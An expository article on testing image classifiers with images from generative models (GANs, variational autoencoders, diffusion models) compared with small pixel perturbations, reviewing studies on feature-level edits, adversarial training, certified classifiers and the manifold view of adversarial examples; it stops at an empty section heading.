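# Testing image classifiers with generated images instead of perturbed ones

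## How image classifiers are tested, and what a generative model adds

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "golden retriever" or "garbage truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs, so nobody can predict their mistakes by reading source code, as Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. Testers instead run the classifier on images and compare its labels with the correct ones.

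The test images may be photographs that the developers kept out of training, edited copies of such photographs, or new pictures from a generative model. A generative model is a neural network that has learned from many examples how pictures of some kind vary and can produce more of them. Researchers have tested classifiers with edited photographs for longer than with generated images, which they have used since about 2018.

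### The held-out test set

Testers usually split a labelled dataset in two. They train the network on the larger part and measure its error rate on the rest, the held-out test set. They use that rate to estimate the error rate on all images from the same source. The estimate has little sampling error. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) put the uncertainty for 10,000 test images at about one percentage point either way, with 95 percent confidence.

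A classifier's accuracy can drop on new images even when they come from nearly the same source as the original test set. Recht and his co-workers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, using the same photo site, a similar period and the original instructions for human labellers. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 83 percent to 72, but the order of the models hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the scores returned almost exactly to their old levels, which suggests that the new images were slightly harder. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports the same pattern of lower scores and stable rankings for two later alternatives to ImageNet. Held-out sets are therefore more reliable for ranking classifiers than for estimating their accuracy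 on new images.

The labels have faults too. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet validation images and judged about 12 percent of the original labels wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8 percent show no object from any class. The highest ImageNet accuracy collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is 91.0 percent. If 12 percent of the labels are wrong, a model with that score must match a wrong label on at least 3 percent of the images.

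A classifier with high average accuracy can also have a defect that matters only under some conditions. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, examined a classifier that detects glasses on faces. Changing the eyebrows or the sunlight lowered its confidence and sometimes reversed its answer. Held-out accuracy does not reveal this unless the test set contains enough faces that differ in those respects.

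### Failing tests and the oracle problem

Write f(x) for the class that the classifier predicts for image x, and O(x) for the class that x really shows. Software testers call O the oracle, meaning whatever supplies the right answer. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, define a failing test as an image for which

f(x) ≠ O(x).

A failing test is one image. A fault is a general defect, such as reliance on the background, that explains many failing tests.

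The left side of the inequality takes a fraction of a second to compute, but the right side needs a person, because if a program could compute O(x) for any image, there would be no reason to train f. This creates the oracle problem, in which a tester can easily make a million new images but has no correct labels for them. The held-out set avoids this problem by using only images that people have already labelled. A tester who goes beyond those images needs some other reason to believe that they know O(x).

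### Borrowing the label of an existing photograph

In a perturbation test, the tester starts with a labelled image x, changes it to x + p, where p is a list of small amounts to add to the pixel values, and assumes that the label stays the same, so O(x + p) = O(x). If the classifier gives a different answer for the edited image, that image counts as a failing test. To keep the assumption credible, the tester accepts only changes whose size ‖p‖ is at most some small bound ε. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) states explicitly that this is still an assumption.

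Researchers mostly measure size in one of two ways. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. Take an image of three grey pixels with values 120, 64 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and edit it to 123, 60 and 200. Then p = (3, −4, 0), so

- ‖p‖₂ = √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5
- ‖p‖∞ = 4

An ℓ∞ bound of ε = 4 allows this edit. The edit (5, 0, 0) has the same ℓ₂ size but exceeds the bound, and (4, 4, 4) stays within it although its ℓ₂ size is larger, about 6.9. An ℓ∞ bound thus permits a slight change to every pixel at once, while an ℓ₂ bound lets the tester concentrate the whole change in a few pixels.

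Pixel values in this research usually run from 0 to 1, so the customary bounds are fractions. Bunzel lists 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, the bounds are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ₂ norm. The two CIFAR-10 bounds are not equally strict, because changing all 3,072 colour values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ₂ size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ₂ bound.

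Random changes this small rarely have much effect, so testers search for harmful ones. A neural network is differentiable, so a program can calculate which change to p will reduce confidence in the right label fastest. The program takes a small step in that direction, checks that p is still within the bound, and repeats. Even classifiers trained to resist such changes lose much of their accuracy. Across the 30 ImageNet models of this kind in Bunzel's comparison, mean accuracy was 73.1 percent on unaltered images and 46.7 percent under a standard set of four attacks.

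### Changes written by hand

Testers can be confident that an image keeps its label if the change to it has a small norm, but this bound excludes other changes that also preserve the label. A photograph of a dog rotated by ten degrees still shows a dog, even though nearly every pixel has a new value and the norm of the change is large. Testers can instead write the permitted change as a formula. The list p then holds the formula's settings, such as an angle and two shifts, and the bound applies to those settings.

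Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width and height. With so few settings, they could test a grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 versions of each picture. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76 percent to 31 percent when an image counted as correct only if the classifier got every version right. Later models still had trouble with much milder changes. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a one-pixel shift significantly altered the network's representation of the image for about 40 percent of test images.

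Fog, blur, snow and sensor noise can also be simulated with formulas. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 such corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images and published the result as ImageNet-C. Their benchmark measures average accuracy over corruptions fixed in advance, whereas the ε-bounded tests measure accuracy on the worst change a search can find. Only the average can indicate how often a classifier will err in use, and only if the corruptions are about as common and severe as those it will encounter.

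Hand-written corruptions also become less useful over time, as models are trained on similar images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in a large web-scraped dataset of the kind used to train current models. Blur is no longer unfamiliar to such models, and their scores on ImageNet-C are levelling off. The researchers responded with six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics of other pictures and scattered stickers. These are unfamiliar enough to show differences between the models, but no camera will produce them.

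Whatever formula the tester uses, the test covers only variation that somebody thought of and could program, and it stays near its starting image. Riccio and Tonella observe that tools working directly on pixels may remain confined to regions reachable from their seeds, or starting images, and leave other valid regions untested. For example, no practical formula turns a photograph of a dog on a lawn into one of a different dog, seen from behind, on a beach.

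### Three families of generative model

A generative model learns that kind of variation from examples. Three families matter for testing.

The *variational autoencoder*, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), joins two networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the list. A plain autoencoder does this too, but its lists can gather in isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, and a list from an empty region may not decode to a recognisable image. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a range of likely values for each number, and the decoder works from a random draw from those ranges. Training penalises both poor reconstructions and ranges that stray from a standard bell curve. The second penalty closes the gaps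 between clusters, so after training a tester can draw numbers from the bell curve, without a starting image, and expect the decoder to make a plausible picture, though these pictures tend to have low fidelity.

A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. As the discriminator improves, it detects remaining differences, which the generator's training then reduces. The results are often more realistic than those of a variational autoencoder. But Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, warn of unstable training and of mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the variety in the data. Mode collapse is a serious defect for a tester because the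 generated images won't reveal the classifier's faults on the kinds of image that are missing.

*Diffusion models* learn to remove noise. During training, a program repeatedly adds a little random noise to an image until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) traces one origin of the method to the variational autoencoder. Many current systems run the process on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end, which saves computation. Diffusion models train more stably than GANs and resist mode collapse, but the repeated steps require a lot of computation for each image. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) name this computational demand and the difficulty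 of controlling the output as the main obstacles to using diffusion models for testing.

### Latent vectors and conditional generators

All three families turn a list of numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture. The set of all possible latent vectors is the latent space. For a diffusion model, the latent vector is the noise it starts from. The latent space is useful because a small step in it can change the object's pose, colour or style, whereas a small step in pixel space only changes pixels.

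BigGAN is a GAN trained on ImageNet. The version that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* takes 128 random numbers and returns a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which is 49,152 values. Searching over 128 numbers is much easier than searching over 49,152 pixel values, and most combinations of pixel values look like static.

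The search still has to stay among vectors for which the generator works properly. BigGAN was trained on vectors whose 128 entries were drawn from a normal distribution, and their ℓ₂ length is typically about 11.3. Reznik and colleagues therefore shrink any vector longer than 11.5 to that length before generating the image. Maryam and colleagues similarly keep each entry within the range that occurred in training.

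A conditional generator takes a second input that specifies what the picture should show. For BigGAN, this input is a list of 1,000 numbers, one for each ImageNet class, and for a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, it is a written description. The generator g turns a latent vector z and a class y into an image g(z, y), and the tester assumes that O(g(z, y)) = y.

Generated tests get around the oracle problem differently. A perturbation test assumes that the change is too small to alter the label, whereas a generated test assumes that the generator produced what the tester requested, so the image need not resemble any existing photograph. The second assumption can also fail, so people have to check whether the image is recognisable (validity) and whether it shows the requested class (label preservation). In some uses, the request does not determine the label. Reznik and colleagues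 blended two classes in one image to find images on which two classifiers disagreed, and had to ask ten people per image which of the two classes it showed.

### Fresh images and altered ones

Testers use generators in three ways that the literature often runs together.

The simplest method is to sample images and test the classifier on them as they are. The tester picks a class, draws latent vectors at random, generates the images and counts the classifier's errors. Because the tester doesn't search for images that fool the classifier, the share of errors estimates a failure rate, at least for images from that generator. The tester can also use the same images to compare several classifiers. *CNS-Bench* (2025) is a similar benchmark of synthetic images, in which a disturbance gradually increases while the layout stays as constant as possible.

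Alternatively, the tester generates a random image and then changes it to make the classifier fail. A program alters the latent vector, or something inside the generator, and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. HyNeA, by Weissl and colleagues, generates an image from noise with a diffusion model and then adjusts a small network attached to that model until the classifier errs. Chen and colleagues draw a random seed for a GAN and alter individual features of it.

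Steering finds failing tests that sampling might take very long to hit, but the proportion of failures among its results is not the classifier's failure rate, because the search selects for failures. Maryam and colleagues' program, for example, looks for a change that turns a right answer into a wrong one, so it stops and returns nothing if the classifier already gets the unsteered picture wrong. A tester who samples without steering would count that picture as a failure.

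A third group of tools encodes an existing test image and alters its latent vector. SINVAD, which is built on a variational autoencoder, adds a random amount to one entry of the vector at a time and decodes the result. *LATTE*, the method of *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), moves each image's vector in a direction set by an example from another class. These changes can be much larger than any ε-bounded edit, but the tools still start from labelled test images and reuse the original labels, on the assumption that the alteration preserved them. They are in substance perturbation tests in latent space, and only sampling, with or without steering, gives fresh inputs.

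In the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, the variational autoencoders started from encoded test images, while the GANs and diffusion models started from random draws. Any difference in results between these types of model may come partly from their starting points.

The generated images are also "fresh" only in a limited sense. Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, to test classifiers that were also trained on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues' GAN was likewise trained on the same kind of data as the classifier under test. Such a generator makes new pictures, but their variation comes from the training photographs.

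### From 2018 to 2026

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) proposed using a conditional GAN to create adversarial images (images designed to cause errors) from scratch, and presented this as a security threat. Software-testing researchers then took up generative models, first with SINVAD and later with a BigGAN-based method by Dunn and colleagues (2021) that worked at the scale of ImageNet. In 2022, Riccio and Tonella compared such tools with others that edit pixels or redraw digits as vector graphics. Diffusion models came later. Maryam and colleagues describe their 2024 study as the first to build Stable Diffusion into a test generator for image classifiers. HyNeA followed in January 2026, and its developers report 20 to 100 percent more relevant failing tests than earlier generative tools at a comparable running time.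 GANs have stayed in use, partly because their latent spaces are easier to control. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) found that mixing a GAN's latent codes exposed more failures than drawing restricted codes at random, and a November 2026 study by Reznik and colleagues still relied on BigGAN.

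## Which faults small pixel edits cannot reveal

Take a photograph of a building and repaint a patch of 100 by 100 pixels from dark grey to light grey, that is, from 0.2 to 0.8 in all three colour channels. The edit changes 100 × 100 × 3 = 30,000 values by 0.6 each, so its ℓ₂ size is

√(30,000 × 0.6²) = √10,800 ≈ 104.

Dunn and colleagues give 3 as the typical ℓ₂ bound for ImageNet. Within that bound, a tester can repaint about eight pixels by changing each color value by 0.6. If the tester edits the whole patch instead, each value can change by only 0.017, or about four steps on the 0 to 255 scale, which is hard to see. The ℓ∞ bounds also exclude the repainted patch, because 0.6 is 153/255 and even a generous bound is 16/255.

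Many ordinary differences between photographs exceed the usual bounds on perturbations. When a dog moves across a lawn, the pixels change both where it stood and where it now stands, and a new background changes most of the picture. Perturbation tests that use these bounds therefore contain no such images.

A looser bound would not solve the problem, because the tester could no longer assume that the label stays the same. The ℓ₂ norm measures how much the pixel values change, regardless of what they depict. Dunn and his co-workers cite pixel edits of ℓ₂ size 22 that completely change what an image shows, so a bound of 104 would let an edit replace the dog as well as move it.

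This arithmetic shows which images the tests leave out, but a test can reveal a fault without including the most obvious example of it. A classifier that recognises palaces by the clear sky above them might also change its answer when someone adds a faint pattern to the sky. A tester who noticed that the edits that change the answer are mostly in the sky might guess the fault. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether tests that leave out these images also miss the faults.

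### Editing features inside a generator

Dunn and his co-workers wanted to change what a picture shows without writing a formula for each change. They used the 512 by 512 pixel version of BigGAN, a generator with 18 layers, each of which passes a set of numbers, its activations, to the next. Earlier research on GANs had found that the first layers mostly carry information about objects, while the last ones represent materials, edges and colours, so they altered only the activations from the first six layers.

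The method starts with a random latent vector z and a class y, from which BigGAN makes a seed image that the classifier labels correctly. If layer i normally outputs gᵢ(o), where o is what it receives from the layer before, the edited generator outputs

gᵢ(o) + pᵢ

and the remaining layers turn the altered activations into an image. When every pᵢ is zero, the result is the original seed. Small additions can make a tower wider or darken the sky, and the later layers adapt the rest of the picture.

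A search then looks for additions that produce a particular wrong answer t. Write f_k(x) for the classifier's confidence that image x shows class k. The search reduces the loss

L(p) = max over k ≠ t of f_k(x) − f_t(x) + c,

where c is a safety margin. The loss becomes negative once the confidence in t exceeds the confidence in every other class by more than c. Suppose that c is 0.1, the true class is "palace" and t is "castle". A seed with confidences of 0.7 for palace and 0.2 for castle has a loss of 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. If an edit changes the confidences to 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is −0.2 and the search can stop.

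The generator is differentiable, so a program can calculate which additions to its activations reduce the loss fastest, as in a search over pixels. The search starts from zero and takes small steps, which usually keeps the total size of the additions small. This size takes the place of the pixel bound. A test took 0.8 minutes on average. Across 1,000 seeds, every finished test was much further from its seed than the usual pixel bounds allow, in both norms.

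### Eight faults put in on purpose

To check whether such tests reveal a known fault, the researchers trained eight faulty classifiers. For each one, they picked two ImageNet classes and a feature that should not matter, then trained the network on several hundred images in which that feature predicted the label. In one set, they labelled buildings under a clear sky "palace" and buildings under clouds "castle", whatever the buildings really were. They confirmed each bias with two small sets of other photographs, one with the same pattern and one with the pattern reversed.

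They then generated 200 tests per classifier, half in each direction, and counted the tests in which the feature had visibly changed as expected from the bias. For example, when a classifier now called a palace a castle, the test counted if the sky had become cloudier.

| Classes and the feature that decides between them | Tests showing the fault, first class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|
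| Wolf (snow) or husky (grass) | 68% | 36% |
| Palace (clear sky) or castle (cloudy sky) | 67% | 73% |
| Screen (switched on) or monitor (switched off) | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver (sloping down) or ballpoint pen (sloping up) | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug (handle on right) or cup (handle on left) | 15% | 16% |
| Alp (strong colours) or volcano (weak colours) | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd (tongue in) or golden retriever (tongue out) | 25% | 34% |
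| Orange (with leaves) or lemon (without leaves) | 69% | 11% |

The average of these 16 figures is 44 percent. Dunn and his co-workers suggest that the low ones may arise because the network learned some other shortcut that accompanies the intended feature, or because BigGAN is bad at making the change. For example, BigGAN rarely generates lemons surrounded by leaves, so few tests that start from a lemon can show the bias.

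The researchers judged the images themselves, which they acknowledge is subjective, and published many examples for readers to check. A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The paper doesn't report how often the same features change in tests of a classifier without the bias. If real castles appear under cloudy skies more often than palaces do, BigGAN might add clouds when turning a palace into a castle, whatever the classifier relies on. Rates of 88 or 94 percent are hard to explain this way, but 9 or 15 percent could be coincidence.

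The paper puts the corresponding figure for older methods at 0 percent. The researchers reached this figure by argument, without running pixel tests on the eight classifiers. They reason that an edit too small to see cannot visibly change the sky. That is true, but the location of the harmful pixel edits might still have helped testers trace the fault to the sky.

They extend the claim to hand-written changes, where it is doubtful. Song and colleagues mention an earlier method that shifts hue and saturation by formula, which would test the alp and volcano classifier directly. Mirroring an image moves a mug's handle to the other side and reverses the slope of a screwdriver, so it would test two of the faults that BigGAN revealed least often. All these changes exceed the small pixel bounds, but testers could make them without a generative model.

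The researchers also knew what to look for. When they applied the method to EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, they got at least 200 failing tests for each pair of classes but could not describe the faults in simple terms. They conclude that the network relies largely on features that people do not use. The experiment therefore shows that generated tests can make a suspected fault visible, but it is weaker evidence that a tester will recognise a fault they did not suspect.

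### Whether the faults differ

Nobody could name EfficientNet's faults by looking, so Dunn and his co-workers tried to compare the two kinds of test indirectly, using adversarial training. This method trains a classifier on images with worst-case pixel edits to make it harder to mislead with such edits. They reasoned that if pixel tests and generated tests reveal the same faults, this training should help against both.

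Two ResNet-50 classifiers were adversarially trained, one against ℓ₂ edits of up to 3 and the other against ℓ∞ edits of up to 4/255. On failing tests made for EfficientNet-B4, they got 56 and 53 percent of the pixel tests right, but only 27 and 24 percent of the generated tests. The gap was much smaller on tests made for an ordinary ResNet-50, where they got 36 and 32 percent of the pixel tests right and 25 and 22 percent of the generated ones. The researchers attribute the smaller gap to the shared architecture, which makes pixel edits carry over more easily.

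The comparison lacks a baseline because the paper does not report how many of the unedited seeds the two robust classifiers label correctly, or whether the pixel tests began with the same seeds. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the method, gives the same two classifiers' ordinary ImageNet accuracy as 57.9 and 55.5 percent, compared with 85.2 for EfficientNet-B4. The robust classifiers' scores of 56 and 53 percent on the pixel tests are therefore close to what they achieve on unedited photographs. If they got only 35 percent of the seeds right in the generated tests, the edits would account for a drop of just 8 to 11 points.

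Wrong labels may also explain part of the gap. In the 2020 experiments, five people voted on each image, and they rejected about 28 percent of the unedited seeds for not showing the requested class. About 80 percent of the edited images made from the remaining seeds kept their label. The 2021 paper describes no such vote for the transfer comparison. If the proportions were the same, only about 58 percent of the generated tests had the right label. The robust classifiers' accuracy on those correctly labelled images would then be at most 47 and 41 percent, which assumes that every answer counted as correct was on one of them. Even at those maximums, they would score lower than on the pixel tests, but the gap would shrink from 29 points to between 9 and 12, assuming the pixel tests were labelled correctly.

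The 2020 paper has stronger evidence because the researchers searched for failing tests against each classifier separately and had people check the images. They measured how much had to be added to the activations before the classifier gave a chosen wrong answer. For changes in the first six layers, the average was 89 for an ordinary ResNet-50, but only 33 and 29 for the two adversarially trained ones. In the last six layers, which control fine detail, it was 7.4 for the ordinary classifier and 141 and 102 for the other two. Adversarial training made the classifiers much less sensitive to fine detail but about three times as sensitive to changes in shape and layout. The researchers suggest that a classifier that ignores fine texture must depend more on coarse features, including misleading ones. On handwritten digits, adversarial training did not affect robustness to coarse changes.

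Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) supply the missing baseline with a controlled experiment in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a GAN on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories and searched for the latent code that best reproduced each photograph. The reproductions formed a dataset of 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images, all of which the generator could produce exactly. They could then change an image's pixels by up to 4/255, or each entry of the same image's latent code by up to 0.02. The latent edits are still perturbations, but they can alter visible features, as Dunn's tests do.

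The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers after different kinds of training.

| Training | Unedited images | Pixel edits | Latent edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| With pixel edits | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| With latent edits | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| With both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Each training method helped mainly against the kind of edit it used. Pixel training raised accuracy by 39 points under pixel edits but by only 7 under latent edits, and latent training barely helped against pixel edits. All four classifiers had similar accuracy on the unedited images, so a weak starting point can't explain the difference. A tester who uses only pixel edits could conclude that training has fixed a classifier when it still fails on nearly all images with small latent edits.

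Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern on two smaller datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a classifier trained with pixel edits got 95.5 percent right under pixel edits and 15.5 percent under latent edits. One trained with latent edits got 2.1 percent right under pixel edits and 96.8 percent under latent edits. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with pixel edits got 50.2 percent right under pixel edits and 8.5 percent under latent edits. Together, these experiments are stronger evidence than the 2021 transfer test that the two kinds of edit expose different weaknesses.

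### Generated images and certified classifiers

Song and his co-workers had already tested classifiers that resist pixel edits in 2018. They searched the latent space of their conditional GAN for an image of one class, the source, that the classifier would assign to another, the target. Later tools search in other ways, but this objective shows what such a search has to balance. It minimises

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

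where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third terms.

- L₀ = −log f(target | x), which falls as the classifier under test becomes more confident in the wrong class.
- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), where m is the number of entries in the latent vector z, and z⁰ is its random starting value. Each entry can move by ε without penalty and pays for any further movement. Without this term, the search might always end at the same image.
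- L₂ = −log c(source | x), where c is a second classifier, trained as part of the GAN. This term favours images that still look like the source class to c.

The MNIST experiments used λ₂ = 0, so no second classifier helped keep the generated image in its intended class. In a variant of the method, the search also added a little pixel noise to the generated image.

The method was tested on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces labelled as male or female (CelebA). Since the images were new, five online workers judged each one, and the majority decided what it showed. Against classifiers with adversarial training, generated images without added noise succeeded in 85.2 percent of cases on MNIST, 84.2 percent on SVHN and 91.1 percent on CelebA. Pixel attacks on the same classifiers succeeded in 10.4, 59.9 and 20.5 percent of cases.

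These percentages measure different things. The researchers counted only images that the classifier had already got wrong, and the attack succeeded when people agreed that the image showed the requested class. A rate of 85.2 percent therefore means that people saw the requested class in 85.2 percent of those images. The classifier's failure rate on freshly drawn images could be far lower. In the tests of certified classifiers, the workers confirmed only about half of the images of the digit 1, compared with more than 80 percent for every other digit.

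The failures were also fairly specific to the classifier the search had targeted. When the researchers ran other classifiers on the confirmed MNIST images, without added noise, a ResNet with ordinary training still got 92.7 percent right, and one with adversarial training got 93.7 percent. Two certified classifiers did worse, at 77.1 and 84.3 percent. Most of these images therefore reveal a weakness in one trained network and are not just badly drawn digits that any classifier would get wrong.

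A certified classifier comes with a mathematical proof about particular images. For a labelled image x, the proof shows that

f(x + p) = O(x) for every p with ‖p‖∞ ≤ 0.1.

When a classifier has a certificate for an image, no search can find a failing test within the certified region around that image. The stronger of the two certified MNIST classifiers, by Kolter and Wong, had a certificate for 94.2 percent of test images, so pixel edits within the bound could cause errors on at most 5.8 percent. Song and his colleagues generated 1,000 misclassified images per digit for each certified classifier. Human labelers confirmed the intended digit in 88.8 percent of the images made for the Kolter and Wong classifier and 86.6 percent of those made for the other.

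The two results do not contradict each other. Redrawing a digit with its stroke one pixel further left changes some pixels from black to white, a difference of 1.0, which is ten times the certified bound. The new digit lies outside the region around the old one, so the proof does not cover it unless it falls inside the region of another certified image. One conference reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper called the comparison "somewhat misleading", because the developers of these classifiers had promised resistance only to small edits. The published paper states that the certificates remain intact. The reviewer also pointed out that all the datasets were small and simple, a limitation that later ImageNet experiments partly address.

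Song and his colleagues also tried larger pixel edits. With a bound of 0.31, edited real digits fooled one of the certified classifiers about as often as the generated images did. But people could tell the edited digit from an unedited one 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for the generated digits. Another reviewer thought the heavily edited images still looked like ordinary digits with a fuzzy background. Either way, the larger bound added noise and did not produce new handwriting.

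### On and off the manifold

Researchers often explain these results using a manifold, a surface on which locating a point takes fewer numbers than in the space around it. For example, locating a point on a curved sheet of paper takes two numbers, although the room around it has three dimensions. Natural photographs may likewise form a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. An edit that moves along this surface gives another natural image, while an edit that leaves it gives an image that no camera would produce.

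A two-pixel example shows why the direction matters. Suppose the first pixel, u, varies from 0 to 1, the second, v, is always 0.5 in natural images, and an image belongs to the class "light" when u is above 0.5. The natural images then form a line.

Classifier A answers "light" when (u − 0.5) + 10(v − 0.5) is positive. It makes no mistakes on natural images, where v = 0.5 and the second term is zero. But if a tester takes the image (0.8, 0.5) and lowers v by 0.04, the sum becomes 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the answer is wrong. This edit moves the image at a right angle to the line of natural images, so a tester whose generator produces only natural images could never find this fault.

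Classifier B ignores v and outputs "light" only when u is above 0.6, so it is wrong on every natural image with u between 0.5 and 0.6. Edits of up to 0.04 to the image (0.8, 0.5) don't reveal this fault because they all leave u above 0.6, but a search along the line soon reaches an image that B misclassifies. A pixel test can still find the fault if its seed is close enough, for example at u = 0.62.

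*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) examines both kinds of failure. It defines an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image x that the classifier f gets wrong even though the original label y is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. That is, f(x) ≠ y, but p(y | x) > p(k | x) for every other class k. The second condition excludes images whose true class has changed.

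The true manifold of natural photographs is unknown, so the researchers built a dataset whose manifold they knew. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. Every image depended only on the letter, the font and these few settings. They then made pixel edits that caused errors and searched for the nearest image that the settings could produce. This was almost always the original letter. The edited image's distance from the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the edit, so the edits left the manifold almost at a right angle, as with classifier A. They found the same for real handwriting in EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

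Searching along the manifold also revealed errors, though these were harder to find. Some changes along the manifold removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas the pixel edits looked like random noise.

Stutz and his co-workers argue that on-manifold errors are ordinary generalisation errors. An image that causes one could occur in the data, so a large enough held-out test set would eventually contain one like it. To test this, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, the error rate on held-out images fell, and searches along the manifold found misclassified images less often. The success rate of pixel attacks barely depended on the held-out error rate, except after adversarial training. The link between held-out errors and on-manifold errors was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, where the generated images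 were less realistic.

This account fits the results of Lin and his co-workers, because training that corrects a classifier on images along the surface need not affect how it treats images beside the surface. It also explains why a generator is useful even if a bigger test set would find the same on-manifold errors. The search can reach a rare combination, such as a palace under heavy clouds, without anyone having to photograph and label one.

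But a generated image can lie off the manifold. People rejected more than a quarter of the BigGAN seeds in the 2020 experiments, and the search then adds numbers to BigGAN's activations, giving combinations that a normal latent vector might never produce. A classifier that gets such an image wrong may not make a similar mistake on any photograph. Stutz and his co-workers used small images, mostly of letters, digits or clothes, so their measurements can't show how often this happens on ImageNet.

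### Later evidence and objections

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) supports the distinction with CIFAR-10 images. In one experiment, a program searched for edits that caused misclassification while keeping each step either on or off a local approximation of the manifold. The successful off-manifold edits were much smaller and looked like low-level noise. One on-manifold edit coloured an aeroplane and shortened its wings, which led a classifier to label the picture as a bird. Such an edit is easier to interpret, but it comes closer to changing what the picture shows.

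Similar evidence exists for CLIP, a more recent kind of model that matches images with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with a description of each class. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that harmful pixel edits shifted CLIP's internal representations of images along directions where the representations of unedited images rarely vary. This result concerns the representations, not the pixels.

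Xiao and his co-workers object that small edits can also follow the natural variation of the data. For each CIFAR-10 class, they ranked the directions in pixel space by how much the training images vary along them. They then restricted small edits to either the 500 directions of greatest variation or the 500 of least. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 12 percent in the first case and 22 percent in the second. They conclude that leaving the data manifold does not fully explain why small edits fool classifiers.

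The size of that set of directions weakens their objection. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class have about 10 to 20 dimensions. If this is right, a flat 500-dimensional space contains many images that are not natural, and an edit within that space can still produce one. The experiment still shows that small edits along common directions of variation are harmful, so there is no sharp line between the faults pixel tests can find and those they can't.

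Salvatore and his co-workers explain pixel attacks differently. They looked at all the inputs that a classifier assigns to one class, such as cat, with more than 90 percent confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this set had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions and included images that look like pure noise to people. Because the set has so many dimensions, every image is close to some input in it. In a simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random point to such a set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rose from very low to the maximum. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted pixel edits better.

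On this account, pixel attacks work because classifiers accept far too many unnatural images, a fault that images from a good generator would not reveal. That would explain why training with latent edits gave Lin's classifiers almost no protection against pixel edits. The account also gives no reason to expect a classifier that resists pixel edits to do well on unusual natural photographs. For example, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, an April 2026 comparison, reports that a current version of CLIP designed for robustness reached only 34.2 percent on ImageNet-A, a collection of unedited photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers.

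## Choosing a generative model

A tester can find faults only on images that the generator can produce. Before searching for failing tests, the tester has to choose a type of generator, the photographs it learns from, and a way of specifying the class. These choices affect how realistic and varied the images are, how often they show the right class, and how much computing and human checking each test needs.

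### From 100 seeds to usable tests

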